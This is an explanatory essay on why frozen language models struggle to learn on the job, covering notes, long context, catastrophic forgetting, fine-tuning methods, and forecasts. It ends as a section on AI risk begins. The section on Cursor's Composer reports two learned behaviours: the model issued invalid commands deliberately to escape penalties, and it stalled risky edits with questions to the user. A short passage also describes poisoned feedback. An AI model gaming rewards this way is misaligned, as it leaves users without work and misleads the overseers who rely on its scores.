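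The agent has to cut each session to 500 tokens to fit a thousand of them into half the window, leaving the other half for the current job. It also has to decide what to keep before it knows which details will matter. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compression lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules the agent was supposed to follow.

Compression does much less harm within a single job. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 programming problems. With summaries of earlier work and a context window of only 48,000 tokens, their accuracy was 1.7 and 0.7 points higher, respectively, than with a larger window, which is practically no difference. But an agent fixing a bug mostly needs to know what it has just tried, while an office agent may need something it saw months earlier.

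An agent that searches its past sessions can keep them whole, but it can read only a few at a time. Ten full sessions take up 200,000 tokens but are only 1% of the total, so the agent depends heavily on finding the right ones. In *Memento-Skills*, the specially trained search put the right skill first for 60% of 140 test queries and in the top ten for 90%. Ordinary keyword search put it first for 32%. Searching also works badly for lessons that no single session contains. If a supplier raises its prices by 1% every month, each invoice looks normal and a search for unusual prices may find nothing.

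A larger context window would ease the problem if models could use everything in it. They have become much better at finding information in long texts. In one test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March on texts between about half a million and a million tokens long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at that length in September, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

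Reasoning about many parts of a long text is harder than finding one passage. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests this with questions about networks of connected items. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% with 200,000 tokens of text and 60% with 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither model's scores changed by a statistically significant amount, so length may matter less than the difficulty of the question. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that most models' accuracy dropped sharply on problems with more than ten logical steps, even though the texts were well within their context windows. GPT-5.5 did well up to 16 steps.

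Reading a long history for every job is also slow. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that with GPT-5.6 models, each additional block of text adds a longer delay than the one before, while with Claude models each block adds nearly the same delay.

### Facts, procedures and new abilities

The evidence that frozen models can learn on the job is strongest for facts, such as a supplier's billing habits. A short note can contain the whole fact, and a model can use it as soon as it reads the note. The main risks are that the model won't look up the note or will keep trusting it after the fact is no longer true.

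There is also good evidence that models can learn procedures, meaning sequences of steps such as handling a disputed bill, as long as the new case resembles an old one. When Zhang and colleagues put records of past episodes in GPT-5.4-mini's context window, its success rate on household tasks in a text simulation rose from 54% to 90%. In the banking experiment, agents also learned procedures from corrections, though much less reliably.

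Some skills are hard to put into words, like the office employee's knack for spotting a suspicious total. She could tell the model in a note to check unusual totals, but that leaves out what makes a total unusual. Even when a solution can be written exactly, describing it in ordinary language can lose something. In one of Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, agents succeeded 86% of the time when they saw solutions to related puzzles as program code, and 66% when they saw them in ordinary language.

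Examples may work better than descriptions for such skills. The model may pick up the pattern from past invoices marked as suspicious or fine, without anyone having to state it. But if each case and its correspondence take up 20,000 tokens, 50 cases fill a million-token window, and the employee's judgement may come from thousands. The size of the window therefore limits learning most for the skills that most need raw examples.

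A new ability would let the model do something it previously couldn't do even with the best instructions. For such a task, p in the formula is close to zero for any note written in words. A note that contains working code can get around this, because the system can run the code to do what the model can't do unaided, but somebody has to write the code first.

None of these experiments clearly shows a frozen model gaining an ability in this sense. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 banking tasks that it had never solved without notes, but the researchers had given it the solutions, so it may only have lacked information. GPT-6 Astra learned new ARC-AGI-3 games, but it may have used problem-solving skills it already had from training. A convincing experiment would start with tasks that a model fails even with the best instructions experts can write, then test whether the model can solve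 new tasks of the same kind after practice.

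## Why is it hard to keep training a model after release?

If notes can't give a model a new ability, further training might, since training produced all its existing abilities. The developer can resume training at any time. But the same weights support many abilities, so changing them to improve one can damage others. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a model with only one weight.

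### Forgetting with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its error on an old task, which researchers call the loss, is (w − 1)². Training on that task sets w to 1, where the loss is zero. The developer then trains the model on a new task with a loss of (w − 3)², using data from only that task, and w moves to 3. The new loss falls to zero, but the old loss rises to (3 − 1)² = 4. Nothing stops w before it reaches 3, because the new data contain no information about the old task.

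Training on both tasks together minimises (w − 1)² + (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 2, where the loss on each task is 1. No single value of w can bring both losses to zero.

A second weight, v, can remove the conflict. Suppose the old loss is still (w − 1)², the new loss is (w + v − 3)², and the model starts at w = 1 and v = 0. Raising only v, to 2, would make both losses zero. But training on the new task alone raises both weights equally, because both reduce the new loss equally fast, and it stops at w = 2 and v = 1, where the old loss is 1. A large model has billions of weights and can probably learn many more tasks without losing the old ones, so the difficulty is getting training to find weights that work for both.

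### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing old training data with the new. It works well, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. If a company adds one task a month and replays all the earlier ones in full, the first year takes 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 rounds of training instead of 12. Replaying only a sample is cheaper but prevents less forgetting. A developer can also retrain the whole model on everything. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues) cites estimates that this costs tens of millions of dollars for a model on the scale of GPT-4.5.

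In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues proposed a method that needs no old data during later training. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the old task:

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task. The sum runs over every weight i, where w_i is the weight's current value and w_i* is its value at the end of training on the old task. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight matters to the old task, based on how sharply the model's answers change when the weight does. The developer chooses λ to set how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

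In the two-weight example, F is 2 for w and 0 for v. The penalty therefore keeps w at 1 and lets v rise to 2, which solves both tasks and avoids unnecessary forgetting. If the penalty protected v as strongly as w, each task's loss would be about 0.44. With only one weight, the tasks conflict and the method can't solve both. At λ = 1, it reaches w = 2, the same compromise as training on both tasks together.

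Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget earlier tasks, and protecting all weights equally kept it from learning new tasks properly. Elastic weight consolidation let it learn new tasks while still performing well on earlier ones. They then trained networks on ten Atari games, with scores capped at 1 (human level) for each game. Ordinary training never got the total above 1, while the new method produced networks that could play several games. Those networks also had stores of recent experience and a few weights for each game, so the penalty alone doesn't explain their performance.

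Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments in a paper of the same title and again found much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks. Digit recognition is very different from what a modern language model does, though. The penalty also ignores interactions between weights, and F_i describes the old task less accurately as the weights move away from the old solution.

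### Changing fewer weights

Developers often adapt a finished model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A layer of the network normally multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. With LoRA, it multiplies the input by W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 between them. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place it affects every input, so the model can still lose abilities it had before.

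How much LoRA reduces forgetting depends on the new material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning, which means continuing to train all the weights. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA models scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities, and fully fine-tuned models scored 0.545. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost identical, at 0.616 and 0.613. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA models often, but not always, forget less even when both methods learn the new task equally well.

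Sparse memory fine-tuning limits changes much more tightly. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one ordinary layer had been swapped for a memory with a million slots. Each token reads only a tiny fraction of the slots. To teach the model a fact, the researchers updated just 500 slots, chosen by a score that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

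score = (share of lookups that go to the slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text the researchers used for comparison (1,000), and n is how many of those batches used the slot. Suppose two slots get the same share of lookups for a new fact, but one appeared in 999 of the ordinary batches and the other in 9. The logarithms for the two slots are about 0.001 and 4.6, so the second scores thousands of times higher. The first probably does something general, such as helping with grammar, so changing it would be risky.

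Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then checked its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and only 11% with sparse memory, which also learned the new facts at least as well. In this comparison, sparse memory used a different training algorithm from the other two methods, but it still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

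In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result when they trained an even smaller model, with 0.5 billion weights, on 60,000 medical exam questions.

| Method | Medical exam | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
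| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

Sparse memory almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned less than half as much as with full fine-tuning. The two teams' results may differ because Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from pre-training onwards, whereas Gupta and colleagues added theirs to a finished model. The exam was also very hard for such a small model, and guessing among the four options would score 25%.

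Adding memory to a finished model makes it larger, by 10.5% in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. In an earlier project, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), the same team replaced existing layers with memory instead, but had to retrain the model to write coherently before teaching it anything new. When Gupta and colleagues tried replacement, the model lost 5 to 8 points on general knowledge and gained only about one on the medical exam.

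### Learning from the model's own answers

The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from another source, while in reinforcement learning it learns from scores on its own answers. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the two methods by training a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. Supervised fine-tuning could match reinforcement learning on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged.

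One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does. For example, a question might have two right answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. The model initially answers A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards both right answers, so the model might end up answering A 78% of the time, B 20% and C 2%. Supervised fine-tuning on written examples that always use B might instead produce 1%, 97% and 2%. Both versions are right 98% of the time, but supervised fine-tuning has reversed the model's preference for A.

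The researchers measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is 1.27 for the first version and 2.86 for the second. In a small network that sorted digits into odd and even, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. No measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

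Training a model on only its own correct answers also kept the divergence small, and it protected earlier abilities about as well as reinforcement learning did. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning even beat reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the set of correct answers closest to the network's existing behaviour. The researchers don't know why larger shifts do more damage, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

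A model that never gets an answer right has difficulty learning from its own answers. Examples can help, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use them without training the model to copy them. One copy of the model, the student, is given a question and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, is given the same question along with an expert's answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. In effect, this moves into the model's weights what it can do with an example in its context window.

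On one set of tool-use tasks, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right command 42% of the time as the student, working alone, and 100% of the time as the teacher, with the expert's answer in view. The researchers then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It improved on each while keeping its earlier skills, whereas under supervised fine-tuning each new skill damaged the earlier ones.

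Self-distillation also worked for facts. After training on material about natural disasters from 2025, the model answered 89% of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. It got 91% when the researchers gave it the right article with each question, so for these facts self-distillation worked almost as well as supplying the source. On questions that required the new facts but didn't refer to them directly, such as which countries had needed aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%.

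The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and it needs a model that is already good at learning from examples. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with this method than with supervised fine-tuning, one with 7 billion did 4 points better, and one with 14 billion, the largest size tested, did 7 points better. Some forgetting remained. The method also had trouble turning a model that answers immediately into one that reasons step by step, so it may be weak at teaching the most unfamiliar abilities.

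Agents often get an error message rather than an expert's answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that uses such messages to guide the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, in programming tests, this method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

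### Models that prepare their own lessons

Training a model on a short document can teach it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion weights questions about short passages it couldn't see. It got 32.7% right before training and 33.5% after training on the relevant passage. Their system, SEAL, has the model write out implications of the passage and then trains it on them. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing implications that lead to the best answers after this training. This raised the score to 47.0%, slightly above the score from training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

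SEAL didn't solve forgetting, and the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages as new ones arrived. Testing each set of implications took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training and testing a new version of the model. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five attempts per passage, would take four to six hours if run one at a time. Every passage also needed questions with known answers, which most office documents don't have. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that used a model with 8 billion weights, points out that a model could in principle redesign its own scaffold in this way too. However, both projects let the model choose only training data and settings.

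Zweiger and colleagues also used test-time training, which temporarily adjusts a model's weights for the problem it is solving. They gave a model with 1 billion weights a few solved examples of a visual puzzle. With the examples only in its context window, the model solved none of the test puzzles. SEAL instead trained it on rotated, reflected and otherwise altered copies of the examples, using settings the model had chosen, and 72.5% of attempts succeeded. Changing the weights clearly worked better than in-context learning here, but the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the method could solve them. Larger models are also much better at learning in context.

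Test-time training doesn't produce lasting learning if the system discards the changes after each problem. Bell and colleagues warn that keeping the changes brings back the risk of forgetting. Nested Learning, an approach from researchers at Google, is meant to limit forgetting by updating different parts of a network at different rates. Some parts change after every short stretch of text, while others change rarely and preserve older knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers added layers that work this way to a Llama 3 model and had it learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model lost much of its ability to translate Manchu once Kalamang was in its context window. The modified model, with three rates of updating, did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone.

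These experiments all used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none followed a model through months of varied work, which is what the office would need.

### Retraining on users' feedback

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, already retrains its commercial coding model, Composer, on how people use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

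In tests that compared versions on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses were 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, and the company hasn't published how much the model forgets. The short cycle probably helps limit forgetting, because the training data come from a nearly identical version of the model, much as in *RL's Razor*.

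Composer's weights still don't change between releases, and each new version goes to everyone. A user's correction is a tiny part of the next batch of training data, and the model is unlikely to have retained it by the next morning. This retraining can make Composer better at what most users want, but it won't teach it which of one office's suppliers bills twice every December. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

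### Unreliable feedback

Jackson and colleagues call their training signal noisy and say they need large batches to see progress. Suppose 10% of conversations include a dissatisfied reply, and a better version would reduce that to 9.7%, a relative drop close to Cursor's. A company would need about 155,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 invoices a month, the office would take more than 60 years to collect that many. It would need much bigger improvements or explicit corrections from its accountant.

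Feedback is also sparse when an agent works for hours before anyone judges the result. Cursor's description of Composer 2.5, a later version, notes that one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single reward for the whole attempt does little to show which steps helped and which hurt.

Even plentiful feedback can teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A small company that trained its own model might not have anyone watching for such problems.

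### Poisoned and private data

Some people will give misleading feedback on purpose. For example, an attacker could open many accounts and reward a shared model for harmful behaviour. In the office, misleading feedback can be harder to spot. If a dishonest supplier's invoice gets past both the model and the accountant, the records show a successful payment, and training on them makes the model more likely to pay the next fraudulent invoice.

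A bad lesson is also harder to remove from weights than from notes. Once somebody finds a bad note, they can delete it. The weights contain no separate entry for each lesson, so the developer may have to return to an earlier version of the model and lose everything it has learned since.

Removing private information is difficult for the same reason. If a shared model has trained on one company's prices, a competitor might get the model to reveal them, and deleting the original files won't undo the training. Replay adds to the problem because the developer has to keep old records to train on them again, as Goyal and colleagues mention.

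### A separate model for each customer

Giving each customer a separate model would stop them from seeing each other's information, but it could be very expensive. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. With a shared model, one reading can produce a token for every user in a batch. If 64 users each have a completely different model, the same work takes 64 readings.

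LoRA greatly reduces the reading and storage this requires, because customers can share the main weights and have only their own add-ons. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the add-on was about 1.8% of the size of the model. At that ratio, serving 64 users would require reading the shared weights once and 64 add-ons, equivalent to about 2.2 full readings. If a full model takes up one terabyte, 10,000 separate copies need 10,000 terabytes of storage, while one shared model and 10,000 add-ons need about 180.

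The remaining difficulty is mostly maintaining thousands of different versions. Each one needs suitable training data and its own checks for forgetting, and safety tests of the original model no longer fully cover it. An add-on also fits only the weights it was trained with, so the developer has to retrain it for each new model. Notes are easier to transfer because a new model only has to read them.

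## Is the lack of lasting learning a ceiling or a delay?

Notes and further training each give a model part of what an employee gains from months on the job, but so far not all of it. People disagree about how much the missing part matters. It is a ceiling if models of the present kind can't get past a certain level however much developers scale them up, and a delay if developers will either make models that retain what they learn or improve them so much in other ways that the problem stops mattering. Most people who worry about the problem predict a delay, sometimes a long one.

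### Why experience might be most of a job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, made the best-known case that the lack of lasting learning is a serious problem. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work. It bothered him more that he couldn't help them improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing what the audience liked and correcting their own mistakes, while a model lost what it had picked up about his preferences at the end of every session. He thinks people are valuable mainly for their ability to build up context and learn from failure, and less for their raw intelligence.

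Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and having the next student read notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. The comparison works well for skills that are hard to describe, but a lot of office work is closer to following written steps.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a better example. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel answers that the lab would need one training project for the way it prepares its slides and another for the next small task, while a person needs neither.

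Patel also thinks developers' spending shows that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. They pay to train models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things at work. This argument is weaker. Teaching a model to use a spreadsheet once is cheaper than having it learn again at every customer, as Patel partly concedes. And a company that expects to have models that learn better in two years still needs something to sell until then.

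The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that something other than the inability to learn was holding models back on most useful tasks. In software, he argued, they couldn't yet match what a person does in three hours, and a lack of on-the-job experience can't explain much of a failure on so short a task. This objection was good in 2025 but has weakened as models have improved at longer tasks, because a model with fewer other weaknesses will more often be limited mainly by its inability to learn.

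Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. His explanation, in the line Patel used to introduce their November 2025 interview, was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, unfreezing the weights won't be enough, because a model that needs thousands of examples will learn little from one office. Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, describes the system Sutskever has in mind as a gifted teenager that arrives knowing little, learns jobs by doing them, and shares the lessons with its other copies.

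### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Patel argues from his experience with current models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more theoretical argument in 2026, which goes roughly like this:

1. Real continual learning permanently changes the learner and builds new knowledge on top of old. Examples are a program that teaches itself a game over a million matches and a person who spends 20 years in a field.
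2. Training by imitation teaches a model to produce what a learner would do or write next. The developer then freezes the weights.
3. To imitate the learner's future progress, the frozen model would have to work out where all the learner's internal changes would lead, without changing its own weights.
4. A network with fixed weights can't run another full-sized learning process inside itself. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out.
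5. So imitating learners doesn't teach a model to learn continually, and a longer context window won't change that.

For example, Byrnes thinks a frozen model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an area of abstract mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the studying itself well enough to replace someone who spends years building a new field.

The second premise is a little out of date, since developers also use reinforcement learning, which may teach a model good ways to explore and learn within its context window. But they still freeze the weights afterwards, so the fourth premise, which is a question of degree, matters most. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of learning steps. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than typical people, which suggests that the number isn't tiny. A short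 game is still very different from a 20-year career, and nobody knows where the limit lies between them.

As a test, Byrnes suggests putting a textbook on a completely unfamiliar science into the context window and seeing whether the model can criticise and extend it. He is sure the model would fail, but this is his opinion, not an experimental result.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps retraining its own weights, and he says explicitly that he isn't claiming that language models can't lead to superintelligence. The office also needs its model only to learn the habits of a few hundred suppliers, not to found a new science, and the argument gives little reason to think that a frozen model with good records couldn't learn those habits.

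### A score of zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 points and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for long-term memory storage.

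In the memory tests, an evaluator might give the system a phone number, a short story or a procedure for cleaning up data, then ask about it after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. The system must answer in a new session with external tools switched off. If notes count as an external tool, every frozen model must score zero, because nothing else could carry the information between sessions. That score would only confirm that the weights are frozen. If notes are allowed, remembering a phone number is trivial.

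Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a "contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness. They argue that long context windows are expensive and won't scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. That may be true, but the tests don't measure it. The tests also mainly check whether a system remembers what it was told, so a system could get all 10 points without getting better at spotting a suspicious invoice.

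The overall score also depends on how the individual scores are combined. A system with perfect scores for everything except memory storage, where it scored zero, would average 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average can hide such a severe deficit. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the same system zero. An employer couldn't tell from either figure how much work the system could do, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

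### Is a longer context window enough?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that models may not need lasting learning for most purposes. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that the broad knowledge from training, combined with in-context learning, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of the learning people do on the job, and said that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read.

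A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours, or about six working days, to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time reading would fill about 20 such windows. Amodei considers longer windows an engineering problem that mainly involves training on longer texts and finding the memory to serve them. Patel replied that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but have grown much more slowly since. He added that users notice models getting worse as the window fills up.

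Amodei's best evidence is programming. He said that customers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the whole codebase at the start of a job. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of the relevant experience is written down. Both points seem right, which suggests that a company could reduce the problem by writing more down. *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends roughly this, using long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation instead of changing the weights. So far, though, notes have worked much better for facts and recurring cases than for skills that are hard to describe.

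By June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel took the case for huge context windows more seriously but still rejected it. A store of raw experience grows with every lesson, whereas people compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it to new situations. He also pointed out that many skills can't be practised in a simulator. A model can attempt the same programming task a thousand times in parallel, but it can't replay an election or a court case, so it would have to learn from very few examples.

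Others think the loss is small compared with what models can already do. Transformer quotes Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that models stuck at about their current level would still have a transformational impact. Patel disagrees, but less than it sounds. In 2025 he guessed that AI would replace less than 25% of white-collar employment if progress stopped completely, though replacing even half that share would be an enormous change.

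### How long a lesson waits for the next model

A frozen model's successor can learn from its mistakes if the developer trains on records of how people used it. Suppose a developer releases a new version every R months and stops collecting data L months before each release. A lesson waits R/2 months on average for the next cut-off, then L months for the release:

average wait = L + R/2

Anthropic had released Fable 5 by June 2026, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 followed by November, so R was about two and a half months. If L is three months, which is a guess, the average wait is a little over four months. At Cursor, where the whole cycle takes about five hours, the average wait is under eight hours. Both figures are best cases, because they hold only if the lesson is in the training data. Patel complained in June that developers mostly waste what their models could learn from deployment.

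Common lessons are much more likely to get into the training sample. If the developer trains on a random million out of a billion sessions, a mistake that occurs in one session in 10,000 will appear about 100 times. The accountant's correction about the December supplier happens once, so it has a 99.9% chance of being left out. Even if it were included, it would be a bad lesson for a shared model, because holding the second invoice would be wrong for an office whose supplier does deliver twice. Many companies also won't let a developer train on their invoices.

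Patel expects learning across a fleet to bring diminishing returns for a similar reason. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from deployment, but the next thousand would learn less because they would mostly meet the same situations.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce either a ceiling or a delay. The office's model gets 20% of invoices wrong. Suppose 15 of those 20 points come from general weaknesses and 5 from not knowing this particular office. Suppose also that each release removes a quarter of the remaining general errors. After eight releases, or 20 months, the model gets 93.5% right, but it can never get above 95%, so the employee, at 97%, stays ahead.

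Now suppose that notes recover 3 of the 5 points. The limit rises to 98%, and the model overtakes her after ten releases, or about two years. She would stay ahead only through knowledge that is both private to the office and hard to write down, such as her feel for a suspicious total. Neither notes nor new releases supply much of that knowledge, so the length of the delay depends heavily on how much of it a job involves.

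### The forecasts so far

| Person | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, of AI 2027 | 2025 | Even odds of this by the end of 2028 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Five to 20 years until models learn like people |
| Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026 |
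| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of continual learning within a year or two |

Kokotajlo's date is earlier than Patel's mainly because Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research first, which would speed up work on learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. This objection isn't decisive, because a researcher can design a learning method without learning that way.

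Douglas's forecast looks too optimistic. In October 2026, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* still described released models as having fixed weights. Cursor's frequent retraining of one shared model comes closest to what he predicted. The deadlines for the other forecasts haven't passed. Amodei also gave roughly even odds that an AI video editor would be as good as a person with six months' experience of the job within one to three years, between early 2027 and early 2029.

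Researchers still disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a reason to be optimistic, since he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget slightly less. He thinks a system that learns like a person would also have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

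In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason there might be no superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a future he thought unlikely, in which models master everything in their training but never generalize well beyond it, and nobody solves continual learning.

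### Six months in the same job

The most useful experiment would extend a repeated-exposure test to six months and compare the agent with a new employee doing the same job. The agent would keep its notes and use the same model version throughout. If Patel is right, the agent should improve for a few weeks, while there are still facts to write down, and then level off while the employee keeps improving. If Amodei is right, an agent with a large enough context window should roughly keep up with the employee. The comparison matters because an agent might also level off when the job has nothing left to teach.

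At the end, the researchers could give the same notes to the newest model. If it performed much better, general ability had been the main problem, which would support the view that the lack of lasting learning is a delay. They could also train another copy's weights on the six months of records. If that copy handled new cases better than a copy with all the records in its context window, changing the weights would have added something that text alone could not.

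The experiments with notes so far have been much shorter and didn't compare agents with people doing the same job. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' finding that early gains from notes later shrank or disappeared, which slightly favours Patel. OpenAI's agents got much better at their staff's longer tasks between March and October 2026, but new models came out during those months, so the gains are better evidence for improvement through releases than for learning on the job.

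Patel's podcast is a small case study. In June 2025 he gave models 5 out of 10 for tasks such as choosing clips. In February 2026 he told Amodei that they might manage 7 out of 10, but that he still couldn't coach them as he would an employee. According to an advertisement on Patel's page in September, his team was now using Grok Bot, an xAI agent that picks out the best clips and uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits to each rough cut. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and he still employs editors. But if it is even roughly accurate, better models and a file of notes took over part of the editors' work in 15 months, even though continual learning remained unsolved.

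## Do these limits reduce the risk from further scaling?

A model that can't learn on the job will disappoint an employer who wants to automate an office, but it may come as a relief to people who worry about what AI could do. The case for relief goes roughly like this:

1. To do serious harm, an AI system has to succeed in situations that are new, open-ended or full of people trying to stop it.
2. Benchmarks overstate how often models succeed in such situations.
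3. Models with frozen weights can't pick up on the job what they lack.
4. Scaling up present methods, with larger models, more data and more computing power, won't change this.
5. So further scaling adds little risk of serious harm.

Few people make this exact argument, but many make parts of it, and there is good evidence for some of those parts. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed its tests, and agents' notes have worked badly for skills that are hard to describe. But AI systems sometimes succeed even where their success rates are low, and those rates have been rising, including on freelance projects.

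Different harms also require different abilities. A model could be useless for teaching a beginner to work in a laboratory and still be very good at breaking into computers, so the argument could hold for biology but not for cyberattacks.

### AI as a normal technology

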